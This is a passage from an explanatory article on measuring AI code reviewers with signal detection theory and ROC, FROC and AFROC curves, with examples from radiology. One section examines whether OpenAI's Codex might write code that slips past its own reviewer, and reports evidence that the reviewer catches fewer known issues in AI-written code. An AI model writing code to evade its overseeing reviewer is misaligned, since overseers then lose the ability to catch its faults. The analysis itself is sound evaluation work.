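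The counts, however, give only the ratio of the sensitivities. Calculating each sensitivity also requires the number of faults there were to find. An evaluator needs the prevalence to draw the precision line on the ROC plot, and also to draw a second line from the number of flags. Ratigan and colleagues use this second line to represent the number of alarms that hospital staff can handle. The two lines cross at a single point, which gives the reviewer's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

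Counts can still rule out some explanations of a rising rate. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, Cursor raised Bugbot's resolution rate from about 52% to over 70% while more than doubling the number of resolved bugs per pull request. Bugbot must therefore have reported more bugs per pull request, probably about 50% more. So the rate didn't rise simply because Bugbot stopped reporting everything except the obvious faults.

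The ratio of counts means little if the reviewers work on different code. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* points out that a provider with lower sensitivity can detect more lesions than a better one if its patients are at higher risk. Similarly, if reviewer B works on a team where half of all changes are faulty, it finds 100 faults per 1,000 changes and has an acceptance rate of 68%. It then looks better on both measures than reviewer A, which finds 40 on the careful team and has a rate of 33%.

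### OpenAI's comparison of AI-written and human-written code

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on the same underlying model as its code reviewer, so the model might learn to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues used acceptance rates to investigate this. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer "remains similarly effective", suggesting that oversight was "not being meaningfully weakened". They acknowledged that no clean direct measurement exists and that the two kinds of pull request differ.

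The 7-point difference in acceptance rate could reflect a weaker reviewer, or it could have nothing to do with the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer has reviewer A's sensitivity and false-positive rate on human-written code, and authors have the habits of reviewer A's team. An acceptance rate of 53% then implies that about 18% of human-written changes are faulty. With no change in the reviewer's accuracy, the rate would fall to 46% on AI-written code if only 12% of those changes were faulty, or if authors accepted 64% of the true flags instead of 75%. But if prevalence and habits were the same for both kinds of code, the rate would also fall to 46% if the reviewer's sensitivity dropped from 80% to about 50%, which most people would call a meaningful weakening of oversight.

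Equal acceptance rates would not have settled the matter either, since reviewers A and B have equal rates but differ in accuracy. If the model had the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it, it might miss most of the faults in its own code and still be right about the few it flagged.

People probably also have different habits for AI-written and human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one and 21 rated it higher. They were judging changes, not responding to comments, so the survey doesn't show which way OpenAI's figures would be off. Authors at OpenAI also often used Codex to make the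 changes that reviewers asked for, so the rates partly reflect how readily an AI agent goes along with a comment.

The 36% gives some information about the number of flags. If each of those pull requests received one comment, and their authors had the same habits as reviewer A's team, then about 19% of AI-written pull requests received a true flag. That would be 93% of the faulty ones if a fifth of all AI-written pull requests were faulty, but 47% if two-fifths were. Trębacz and colleagues give no matching figure for human-written pull requests, so the two groups can't be compared even roughly.

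If authors accept no more than 15% of false flags, the 46% acceptance rate means that at least 36% of the comments on AI-written code must be right, so the reviewer is far from useless there.

Another result in the same post is more relevant to the worry about missed faults. Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's, and the share fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less computation. This could be because the issues in AI-written code were harder to verify. The test measures sensitivity only on known issues, but it suggests the reviewer is weaker on AI-written code. On the other hand, OpenAI has seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix, although Trębacz and colleagues don't separate the AI-written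 ones from the rest.

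## How does signal detection theory separate ability from readiness to flag?

Reviewer B flags sound code less often than reviewer A, but it also catches fewer faults. Caution alone could produce both differences, since any reviewer that reports less will raise fewer false alarms and miss more faults. To find out how much of the difference in faults caught comes from caution, an evaluator has to estimate how many faults reviewer A would catch if it were as cautious as B.

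Signal detection theory offers a way to separate ability from readiness to flag. Statisticians and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s for decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone has just sounded. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they have become less willing to reject an item, not less able to see its faults. Remedies for that reluctance would not help an inspector who had trouble seeing the faults.

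### Evidence and criterion

The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some evidence of a fault, and that a single number can represent the strength of that evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street who combines the sound of footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline into one impression of whether a person is there. In a code change, the evidence might be a missing check, a variable that seems wrong, and a comment that contradicts the line below it.

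Faulty changes produce stronger evidence on average, but a sound change can look suspicious because it does something odd for a good reason, and some faulty changes look ordinary. A plot of how often each strength of evidence occurs would therefore show two overlapping curves, with the one for faulty changes further to the right. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread.

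The reviewer flags a change if the evidence exceeds a fixed strength, called the criterion. The reviewer's sensitivity is the share of the area under the faulty curve that lies to the right of the criterion, and its false-positive rate is the share under the sound curve that lies to the right. Raising the criterion lowers both rates.

A reviewer can catch more faults while flagging sound code less often only if the curves overlap less. OpenAI's reviewer did both once it could search the repository and run code, so the extra access must have improved its discrimination and not just shifted its criterion.

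An AI reviewer may not calculate anything like this number, but the theory still applies because it requires only the reviewer's decisions and the truth about each item. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) points out that researchers can apply the theory without knowing which cues people relied on.

### Calculating d′ and c

The two curves can't be observed directly, but the distance between them can be calculated from the reviewer's two error rates. The calculation uses the function z. z(p) is the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

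Reviewer A flags 10% of sound changes, which puts its criterion 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound change. It flags 80% of faulty changes, which puts the criterion 0.84 below the average faulty change. The two averages are therefore 2.12 standard deviations apart. This distance is d′ (d-prime), the measure of discrimination:

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

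A reviewer that can't tell faulty from sound code at all has a d′ of 0. The matching measure of readiness to flag is c, the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{false-positive rate})\right]$$

| | z(sensitivity) | z(false-positive rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** (80%, 10%) | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
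| **Reviewer B** (20%, 2.5%) | −0.84 | −1.96 | 1.12 | 1.40 |

A positive c means that the reviewer leans toward passing changes, so both reviewers are reluctant to flag, and reviewer B is much more so. Some texts drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of a positive c, and Landy measures c from the average sound item, which would make it 1.28 for reviewer A.

According to the formula for d′, if reviewer A raised its criterion until it flagged only 2.5% of sound changes, as reviewer B does, it would still catch 56% of faults, compared with reviewer B's 20%. Reviewer B's greater caution therefore explains only part of the gap in the share of faults they catch.

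### The same reviewer with a higher criterion

Suppose reviewer A's developer makes it even more cautious, so that it flags only 1% of sound changes. Its d′ stays at 2.12. Since z(1%) is −2.33, z(sensitivity) must be about −0.20, so its sensitivity is about 42%.

Out of 1,000 changes, this version flags 84 of the 200 faulty ones and 8 of the 800 sound ones. The team still accepts 75% of true flags and 15% of false ones, so it accepts about 64 of the 92 flags. The acceptance rate rises from 55% to 70%, but the reviewer is no better at recognising faults and now misses 116 of them instead of 40.

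The developer could also lower the criterion. If reviewer A flagged 30% of sound changes, it would catch 95% of faults, and its acceptance rate would fall to 41%. Whether that would be a good trade depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is, but the most thorough version would look the worst if judged by acceptance rate.

The two reviewers in *CR-Bench* that ran on the same model may differ in this way, because the one that found more bugs also had a smaller share of useful comments. But every pull request in that test contained a known bug, so there is no false-positive rate to calculate d′ from.

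Radiology had a similar problem before signal detection theory existed. In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was a mystery until researchers found that radiologists' different criteria partly explained the disagreement. Radiologists were then told to read every image with a low criterion first, and to re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

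An AI reviewer could work the same way by listing every suspicion and then rechecking each one. If the recheck only discards the weaker suspicions, it raises the criterion. To improve discrimination, the recheck must bring in new evidence, for example by running the code.

### From confidence ratings to an ROC curve

An evaluator doesn't have to run several versions of a reviewer to see how it would perform at other criteria. The reviewer can rate its confidence that each change is faulty. These invented ratings would fit reviewer A:

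| Rating | Faulty changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 84 | 8 |
| Probable | 76 | 72 |
| Possible | 29 | 160 |
| Nothing found | 11 | 560 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 |

The evaluator then chooses which ratings count as a flag. If only "certain" counts, sensitivity is 42% and the false-positive rate is 1%, the same as for the cautious version. If "probable" also counts, they rise to 80% and 10%, and adding "possible" raises them to 95% and 30%. Four ratings therefore give three points on the ROC curve, in addition to its two endpoints, where the reviewer flags nothing or everything.

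The ratings have to cover every change, including those the reviewer would normally pass. If only its posted comments are rated, the curve stops at the reviewer's usual operating point, and nobody can tell what the reviewer would catch with a lower criterion.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises discrimination across all criteria. It is 0.5 for a reviewer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It also has a concrete meaning, which Landy derives: given one random faulty item and one random sound item, the AUC is the probability that the faulty one produces the stronger evidence. If the two curves of evidence are normal with equal spread, then

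$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position back into a share. This gives 0.93 for reviewer A and 0.79 for reviewer B. An evaluator can also join the points with straight lines and measure the area, which requires no assumption about the shape of the curves. With only three points, this gives a slightly low figure for reviewer A, 0.91.

### When d′ misleads

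A d′ calculated from one sensitivity and one false-positive rate depends on the assumptions that the curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ changes with the criterion even when the evidence stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful assumption, and they note that it can be tested with ratings but not with yes-or-no decisions.

The test is to plot z(sensitivity) against z(false-positive rate) for each point. This z-ROC plot is a straight line if both curves are normal, and its slope is the spread of the sound curve divided by the spread of the faulty one. Reviewer A's three points have a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that faulty items vary more than sound ones, which is plausible for code because faults range from obvious to barely detectable.

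Inattention can have a similar effect. The *brms* tutorial fits a model in which a person sometimes responds without taking in the item, and estimates that this happened on about 14% of trials for one participant in a memory experiment. An AI reviewer that never opens the file where a fault takes effect would be in a similar position. Its evidence from the faulty change would look like its evidence from a sound one, so it would flag the change only if its criterion were very low, and then mostly by luck.

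A hypothetical reviewer C has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as reviewer A, 80% and 10%, but a z-ROC slope of 0.6. At this operating point, its d′ is also 2.12. C's d′ rises to 2.54 if it becomes more cautious and flags only 1% of sound changes, and falls to 1.82 if it flags 30% of them. An evaluator who measured d′ before and after such a change in criterion would wrongly conclude that C's ability had changed.

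Evidence can also be all or nothing. Landy describes threshold models, in which the observer either detects something or doesn't. A reviewer that tries to make the code fail might work like this, because it has strong evidence if the code fails and none if it doesn't. It has no weak flags to drop, so it can become more cautious only by withholding some flags at random. That lowers its sensitivity and false-positive rate by the same proportion.

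The table shows what would happen to four reviewers that all start at reviewer A's operating point and cut their false-positive rate to 1%.

| Evidence | Sensitivity | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes vary more (slope 0.6) | 58% | 71% |
| Equal spread (slope 1) | 42% | 70% |
| Sound changes vary more (slope 1.67) | 18% | 64% |
| All or nothing | 8% | 55% |

The 42% for the cautious version of reviewer A therefore depends on the assumption of equal spread. An evaluator who wants to know how a reviewer performs at a stricter setting should test the reviewer at that setting or collect ratings.

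If the slope isn't 1, a measure called $d_a$ can take the place of d′. With m for the slope,

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+m^2}}\,\left[z(\text{sensitivity}) - m\,z(\text{false-positive rate})\right]$$

For reviewer C, this is 1.95 at every criterion. The AUC doesn't depend on the criterion either, and OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, says it is often the more robust choice for applied work. But the AUC includes performance at false-positive rates that no team would tolerate. Reviewer C has a slightly lower AUC than reviewer A (0.92 against 0.93), but it catches many more faults when both flag only 1% of sound changes.

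If a reviewer flags none of the sound changes or all of the faulty ones, z is infinite and d′ has no value. A common fix is to add half an item to both cells of the affected row in the table of outcomes. Landy also describes a 1995 proposal by Hautus, who suggested that adding half an item to all four cells every time is less biased. With either method, a reviewer that flags 0 of 80 sound changes gets a false-positive rate of 0.5/81, or 0.6%.

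This makes d′ depend on the size of the test. A reviewer that makes no mistakes on 20 faulty and 80 sound changes gets a d′ of 4.5, while one that makes no mistakes on 200 faulty and 800 sound changes gets 6.0. High values from small tests are therefore hard to compare.

A reviewer's d′ also depends on the items in the test. Obvious faults produce a higher d′ than subtle ones, so two reviewers' scores are comparable only if both reviewed the same changes or very similar ones.

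### Do language models behave like this?

Three studies from 2026 applied signal detection theory to language models. None tested code review, but each varied something a developer might use to make a reviewer more or less cautious.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. The evidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and Cacioli measured how well this separated correct answers from wrong ones.

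The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, which means confidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. If AI reviewers are similar, the equal-spread formula will give misleading values of d′, though Cacioli's results don't show whether faulty or sound code would have the wider curve.

Cacioli had predicted that temperature would move only the criterion, but the AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures. Meanwhile the answers got worse, with one model's accuracy on trivia questions falling from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes the model's answers as well as its confidence in them, so each setting produced a different set of answers to judge.

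A developer therefore can't trace a reviewer's ROC curve by varying the temperature, because that may change which comments the reviewer posts, not just how many. The result also shows why an AUC calculated only from a reviewer's own comments can mislead. It measures how well the reviewer's confidence separates its true flags from its false ones, and it could rise while the reviewer found fewer faults.

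The ranking of models also depended on the measure. Mistral discriminated better than the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 by $d_a$ (1.97 against 1.39 on trivia questions at a temperature of 1) but worse by AUC (0.71 against 0.77). The two measures would always agree on the order if the evidence followed two normal curves. Cacioli warns that the $d_a$ estimates for Mistral are unstable and that the evidence isn't quite normal, so AUC is the safer measure here.

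Developers are more likely to adjust a reviewer through its instructions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

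The type of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion (c) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. The clarity of the prompt accounted for 19% and 1%, respectively. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing rather than answering, and the average c fell from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with the average d′, about 2.4, this would raise refusals from roughly 74% to 81% of unsafe requests, and from 4% to 7% of safe ones.

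If prompts affect reviewers in the same way, an instruction such as "report only problems you are sure about" would mostly change how much they report. Raising reviewer A's c by the same 0.25 would lift its acceptance rate from 55% to about 60% without improving its ability. A developer who tests prompts by acceptance rate could easily mistake this increase for progress.

The evidence that prompts can shift the criterion without affecting discrimination is mixed, though. When Cacioli told models to be conservative, the criterion barely moved and discrimination got slightly worse. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested newer models, but the three most advanced ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, judged only 28 to 30 requests each. Their study also assumed equal spread, so some of the small differences in d′ could be side effects of the shifts in criterion.

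Another difference between code review and refusal, which could matter more, is that a reviewer often has to look for evidence, whereas a model deciding whether to refuse already has the whole request. Telling the reviewer to run the tests or trace every caller of a function could give it more evidence, and so raise d′.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested more directly whether the criterion can be moved alone. Six models, each in a base version and a version further trained as an assistant, judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock varied the order of the two answers in the question and told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Neither change adds evidence about a particular text, so d′ should stay the same.

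Both prompt changes moved the criterion, c, much more than they moved d′, the measure of ability. Changing the stated share moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. Reversing the order of the answers moved c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. In the 14 comparisons where the models didn't give almost every text the same answer, changing the stated share reliably shifted c every time and d′ three times. The theory is therefore a good approximation for these models, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ between two prompts doesn't necessarily mean that one of them makes the model better at telling the texts apart.

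In an extreme case, one base model called 89% of a set of short messages AI-written with the answer options in one order and none of them with the order reversed. A reviewer asked "faulty or sound?" might likewise flag far more or far fewer changes if asked "sound or faulty?", so evaluators should keep the wording fixed when they compare reviewers.

The models also differed widely in how much they responded to the stated share. Raising the share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds of an AI author by 16, and an ideal judge's odds for each text would rise by the same factor. The base models' odds rose by factors of only 1.2 to 4. According to Landy, people also tend to adjust too little. After assistant training, five of the six models overreacted, with factors from about 40 to more than 50,000. Telling a reviewer that only 5% of a team's changes are faulty should make it more cautious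 about flagging, but the developer would have to measure how much.

Some of the models ranked the texts backwards. One had a d′ of −1.0 on newspaper articles because it rated the human-written ones as more AI-like, which no choice of criterion can produce. The articles contained enough evidence to tell them apart, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated them almost perfectly, but the model misinterpreted it. A poor d′ can therefore mean that a reviewer misreads the evidence it has, in which case giving it more code to read may not help.

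Laubrock could detect this only by using the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the answers alone showed almost nothing about how well the models could discriminate. The same could be true of an AI reviewer that passes nearly everything. It might seem unable to recognise faults because it flags so few changes, but its ratings or probabilities could show that it ranks faulty changes well above sound ones and that its criterion for flagging is just too high.

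## How can ROC analysis handle reviewers that leave any number of comments?

Reviewer A's ROC curve was easy to draw because each change had a single rating. A real reviewer may leave no comments on one change and twenty on the next. Each comment also points to a place in the code, and that place may be wrong.

Sensitivity is still clearly defined as the share of real faults that the comments locate. The false-positive rate is harder to define, because it requires a count of the fault-free places that the reviewer could have flagged. Suppose a reviewer leaves one false comment on a fault-free change of 200 lines and ten functions. The reviewer's false-positive rate is 0.5% if each line counts as one place, 10% if each function does, and 100% if the whole change does.

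Radiologists have the same difficulty with images. In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty calls it naive to count the possible places by dividing the area of the image by the area of a lesion, because lesions vary in size, some regions are more likely to contain them, and radiologists don't look equally hard everywhere. It would be better to count the harmless places that a radiologist found suspicious, but there is no record of the ones the radiologist decided not to mark.

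### The change, the block or the fault

The simplest solution is to give each change the rating of its most confident comment and draw an ordinary ROC curve. This suits a team that uses the reviewer to decide which changes a human should read, but it ignores whether the comment was right. Park (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems*, gives the example of a lung scan with four nodules, on which software marks four spots. The software finds only two of the nodules, and its most confident mark is wrong, but the scan still counts as a hit with that mark's rating of 0.90.

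Whole-image figures can also understate how many findings a stricter cutoff loses. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2018) tested tuberculosis-detection software on chest X-rays at two cutoffs. On images from Shenzhen, the stricter cutoff lowered the share of tuberculosis images the software flagged from 95% to 84%, and the share of lesions it located from 95% to 77%. Some of the lesions it no longer located were presumably on images that it still flagged.

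Whether a study scores whole images or individual lesions can change its conclusion. When three groups of physicians reread X-rays with the software's help, none got significantly better at telling tuberculosis images from normal ones, but all three got significantly better at locating lesions. For the physicians who weren't radiologists, the two measures rose by similar amounts (0.10 and 0.12), so the difference in significance may reflect statistical power more than what the software helped with.

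An evaluator can split each change into blocks, such as functions, and count the fault-free ones. A comment in the wrong function then no longer counts as a hit. But the false-positive rate depends on how the evaluator splits the code. False comments in four fault-free blocks give a rate of 10% if there are 40 such blocks and 50% if there are eight larger ones. Many small blocks will also be trivial, and a reviewer deserves little credit for not commenting on a renamed variable. Some faults don't belong to any block in the change, for instance when the author forgot to update a second function elsewhere.

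Counting individual faults is closest to what the author of the code needs, since each fault requires its own fix. But a change with ten faults then counts ten times as much as a change with one, and the number of places without a fault is again undefined.

*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang et al., 2026) describes review units that range from a chunk of code to a whole pull request, so sensitivities from two benchmarks may not measure the same thing. *Method and System for Image Analysis to Detect Cancer* (2019) lists four possible units for mammography: the patient, the breast, the image and the lesion. If a patient's only tumour is visible in two images and a radiologist marks it in one, the sensitivity is 100% per patient and 50% per image.

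### Counting false comments per change

In free-response ROC analysis, or FROC, the reader marks any number of places and rates each mark. The evaluator then moves the criterion through the ratings, as in an ordinary ROC curve, and plots the share of lesions located against the average number of false marks per case. This doesn't require a count of sound places. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (Sun, Liu and Zhou, 2025) traces the method to a 1977 paper.

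For code review, the axes become the share of faults located and the number of false comments per change. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports results for two of Anthropic's models on 50 pull requests, in which people had listed 136 issues. Each model's results give one point on these axes. Claude Haiku 4.5 located 41% of the issues with 2.3 false comments per pull request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 located 22% with 1.1.

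Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same precision, at 33% and 35%. A team with the habits of reviewer A's team would accept about 35% of Haiku's comments and 36% of Sonnet's, although Haiku found nearly twice as many issues. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Haiku is the better reviewer, but one ROC point per model isn't enough to establish that. They also suggest that Sonnet may be too conservative about what it reports. With a lower criterion for reporting issues, it might match Haiku or do better.

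The area under an FROC curve would be a poor way to compare reviewers, because the horizontal axis has no upper limit. A perfect reader, who finds everything and makes no false marks, has a vertical curve with no area under it. A reader who adds false marks extends the curve to the right and gains area. Across the 20 combinations of reader and imaging method in a dataset that Chakraborty uses, the FROC area had almost no relation to the ordinary AUC.

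The average number of false marks can also mislead. Park points out that 100 false marks on one scan and none on 99 others give the same average as one false mark on each of 100 scans. Developers would probably find the first kind of reviewer much easier to work with, since they could ignore the one review full of false comments.

The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve keeps the FROC curve's vertical axis, the share of lesions located, but its horizontal axis is the share of sound cases with at least one false mark. Both axes run from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve does too. For code, this area is the probability that a random fault gets a higher rating than every comment on a random sound change, with ties counting as half. Missed faults and sound changes without comments tie at the lowest rank.

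A reviewer that never comments therefore scores 0.5, and one that comments on every sound change and finds no faults scores 0. In the ordinary AUC, by contrast, guessing scores 0.5. A reviewer with real ability can score below 0.5 if it comments on a lot of sound code.

In *Extracolonic Findings* (Thorén, Johnsson and colleagues, 2021), five radiologists looked for problems outside the colon on abdominal scans at two radiation doses. For findings that might need follow-up, the area under their curve was 0.48 at the low dose and 0.50 at the standard dose, about what it would have been if they had marked nothing. Yet at the standard dose they marked an average of 8 of the 17 most important findings. Whether their work was useful depends on how valuable those findings were and how much harm the false marks did, and the area takes neither into account.

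AFROC also requires cases with nothing to find. For another task, Thorén and colleagues had very few such cases, so they used a variant that counts false marks from all patients. Evaluators would need the same variant for a benchmark like *CR-Bench*, where every pull request contains a known bug.

### An example with ten changes

An evaluator first needs a rule for when a comment matches a fault. In lung scans, a common rule is that a mark matches a nodule if its distance from the nodule's centre is less than the nodule's radius. Distance isn't enough for code, because unrelated problems can be on neighbouring lines. Kumar and colleagues accept a match if the comment is in the same file as the fault, within five lines of it, and reports a compatible type of problem. If only the file matches, a language model decides. A comment in any other file counts as false, which penalises a reviewer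 for pointing to the root cause of a fault instead of the place where it takes effect.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) describes a judge model that outputs yes or no for each known defect, depending on whether the comment identifies it. The judge can accept valid comments that describe the defect in different words, which scoring by text overlap with a reference comment misses.

In this invented example, a comment matches a fault if it describes the same problem and is in the same file, within five lines of the fault. Each fault counts once, however many comments mention it. The evaluator in the example knows about every fault, which is rarely true in practice. The reviewer rates its comments from 1 (possible) to 3 (certain).

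| Change | Real faults | Comments and their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | True (3), true (1) |
| 2 | 1 | False (3) |
| 3 | 1 | True (2), false (1) |
| 4 | 1 | None |
| 5 | 0 | False (2) |
| 6 | 0 | False (1), false (1), false (1) |
| 7–10 | 0 | None |

The true comments on change 1 concern different faults. Moving the criterion from 3 down to 1 gives three points on each curve:

| Lowest rating that counts | Faults located | False comments per change | Sound changes flagged | Faulty changes flagged |
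|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0.1 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.2 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 1 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.6 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The FROC curve plots the column for faults located against the column for false comments per change. The AFROC curve plots faults located against sound changes flagged. Joining its points with straight lines, and the last point to the top right corner, gives an area of 0.67. An ordinary ROC curve for whole changes plots faulty changes flagged against sound changes flagged, and its area is 0.81. This area is larger mainly because change 2 gets full credit, even though the reviewer missed the real fault and was certain about something that wasn't wrong.

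Suppose the false comment on change 2 is three lines away from the fault. A rule that checked only the file and the distance would count it as a match. The reviewer would then have located four of the five faults instead of three, and its AFROC area would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, an increase nearly as large as the difference between the two curves.

### When radiologists had to recall fewer women

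A laboratory study of mammography shows how these measures can disagree when readers become stricter. In Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues' *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (2019), five experienced radiologists read the same 200 cases, 20 of which had cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. They could recall (call back for more tests) any number of women in the first session, at most 30 in the second and at most 20 in the third. The table gives the median results.

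| | No limit | At most 30 | At most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Specificity | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| AFROC area | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, as they should with a higher criterion. The AUC also fell significantly, which Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues describe as reduced performance. But the d′ values calculated from the median sensitivity and specificity are 1.72, 1.79 and 1.77, so the radiologists seem to have been about equally good at telling cancer from normal tissue in all three sessions.

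The AUC probably fell because the radiologists rated only the cases they recalled. With fewer rated cases, the curve stops earlier, and a straight line from there to the corner treats all the unrated cases as equally suspicious. If the curve had only one point between its ends, its area would be the average of sensitivity and specificity. That average is 0.75 for the third session, which matches the reported AUC. The AUC of an AI reviewer that rates only its posted comments could fall in the same way if the reviewer were told to post fewer.

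The AFROC area didn't change significantly. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues interpret this as consistency in locating lesions, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Four of the five radiologists scored 0.01 to 0.05 lower in the third session than in the first. The fifth radiologist's score rose from 0.59 to 0.73, and this radiologist tended to mark a cancer in only one image even when it was visible in two. With only five readers, one person's marking habits could hide a small decline in the rest. All five also did the sessions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

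### Choosing the operating point

A curve shows the available combinations of sensitivity and false alarms. Choosing among them requires prevalence and costs. Let M be the cost of missing a fault and W the cost of flagging a sound change, with π for prevalence, S for sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate. The average cost per change is

$$\pi(1-S)M + (1-\pi)FW$$

Lowering the criterion is worth doing as long as the extra faults caught save more than the extra false flags cost. On a smooth ROC curve, the best point is therefore where the slope equals

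$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{W}{M}$$

The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives an example in which missing a disease shortens life by half a year and a false alarm shortens it by a tenth as much. If 10% of people have the disease, the slope should be 0.9, and the best setting for the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 17%. If only 1% have it, the slope should be 9.9, and the best setting has a sensitivity of 42% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

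Trębacz and colleagues' formula for the expected value of a comment applies the same reasoning to one comment at a time. Let B be what catching the fault saves, V the cost of checking the comment and D the further damage from a false alarm. A comment that is right with probability p is worth posting if

$$p > \frac{V + D}{B + D}$$

With the earlier made-up values of 60, 10 and 20 minutes, the threshold is 30/80, or 37.5%. The table applies this threshold to reviewer A's ratings of whole changes. It shows the chance that a change with each rating is faulty, on reviewer A's usual team and on the careful team.

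| Rating | Usual team (20% of changes faulty) | Careful team (5% faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 91% | 69% |
| Probable | 51% | 18% |
| Possible | 15% | 4% |

Reviewer A should therefore post "certain" and "probable" flags on its usual team but only "certain" ones on the careful team. On the careful team, posting both kinds wastes about 14 hours per 1,000 changes, while posting only the "certain" ones saves about 13 hours.

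The threshold applies to each comment rather than to the reviewer's average precision. If reviewer A also posted its "possible" flags for the usual team, its precision would be 44%, which is above the 37.5% threshold, so its flags would still save time on average. But the "possible" flags by themselves would waste about 56 hours per 1,000 changes, and a team that looked only at average precision would miss this.

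The threshold also depends on how serious the alleged fault is. If catching a security hole saves ten hours instead of one, the reviewer should report any suspected hole that has more than about a 5% chance of being real. But Trębacz and colleagues note that even a correct comment about style can do more harm than good, for example when it points out a typo in a personal research notebook.

OpenAI can change its reviewer's operating point by changing the instructions. Trębacz and colleagues tried guidelines that ranged from reporting only grave problems the model was sure of to listing everything it could find. These traded precision against recall along a frontier, the best combinations the reviewer could reach. Changing the instructions alone hadn't improved both, but GPT-5.1-Codex, a newer model with access to the repository, had higher precision and higher recall than GPT-5. When OpenAI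 checks code to train its models, it accepts more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. When it reviews code for developers, it accepts missing more mistakes to keep false alarms low.

It is hard to estimate how much harm a missed lesion or a false mark does in practice. According to *Optimal operating point on FROC*, makers of radiology software set the threshold for each site after asking its radiologists how many false marks they will tolerate. The chapter proposes choosing the threshold that gives the largest area under a weighted AFROC curve, in which every case with lesions counts equally, however many lesions it has. It compares this with maximising the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which it describes as too strict. In one modelled example, the area method locates 85% of lesions with 0.30 false marks per case, and the Youden method locates 77%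 with 0.11.

Neither method accounts for how common disease is or how much harm each kind of error does, though. In that model, the average diseased patient has 1.5 lesions. If half of all patients are diseased, the area method's threshold adds about three false marks for each extra lesion found. If only 1% are diseased, it adds about 140, and the stricter threshold might well be better.

Haiku found 26 more issues than Sonnet and made 61 more false comments. A team choosing between the two as they were should prefer Haiku if missing an issue is more than about 2.3 times as bad as making a false comment.

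### Precision-recall curves and F1

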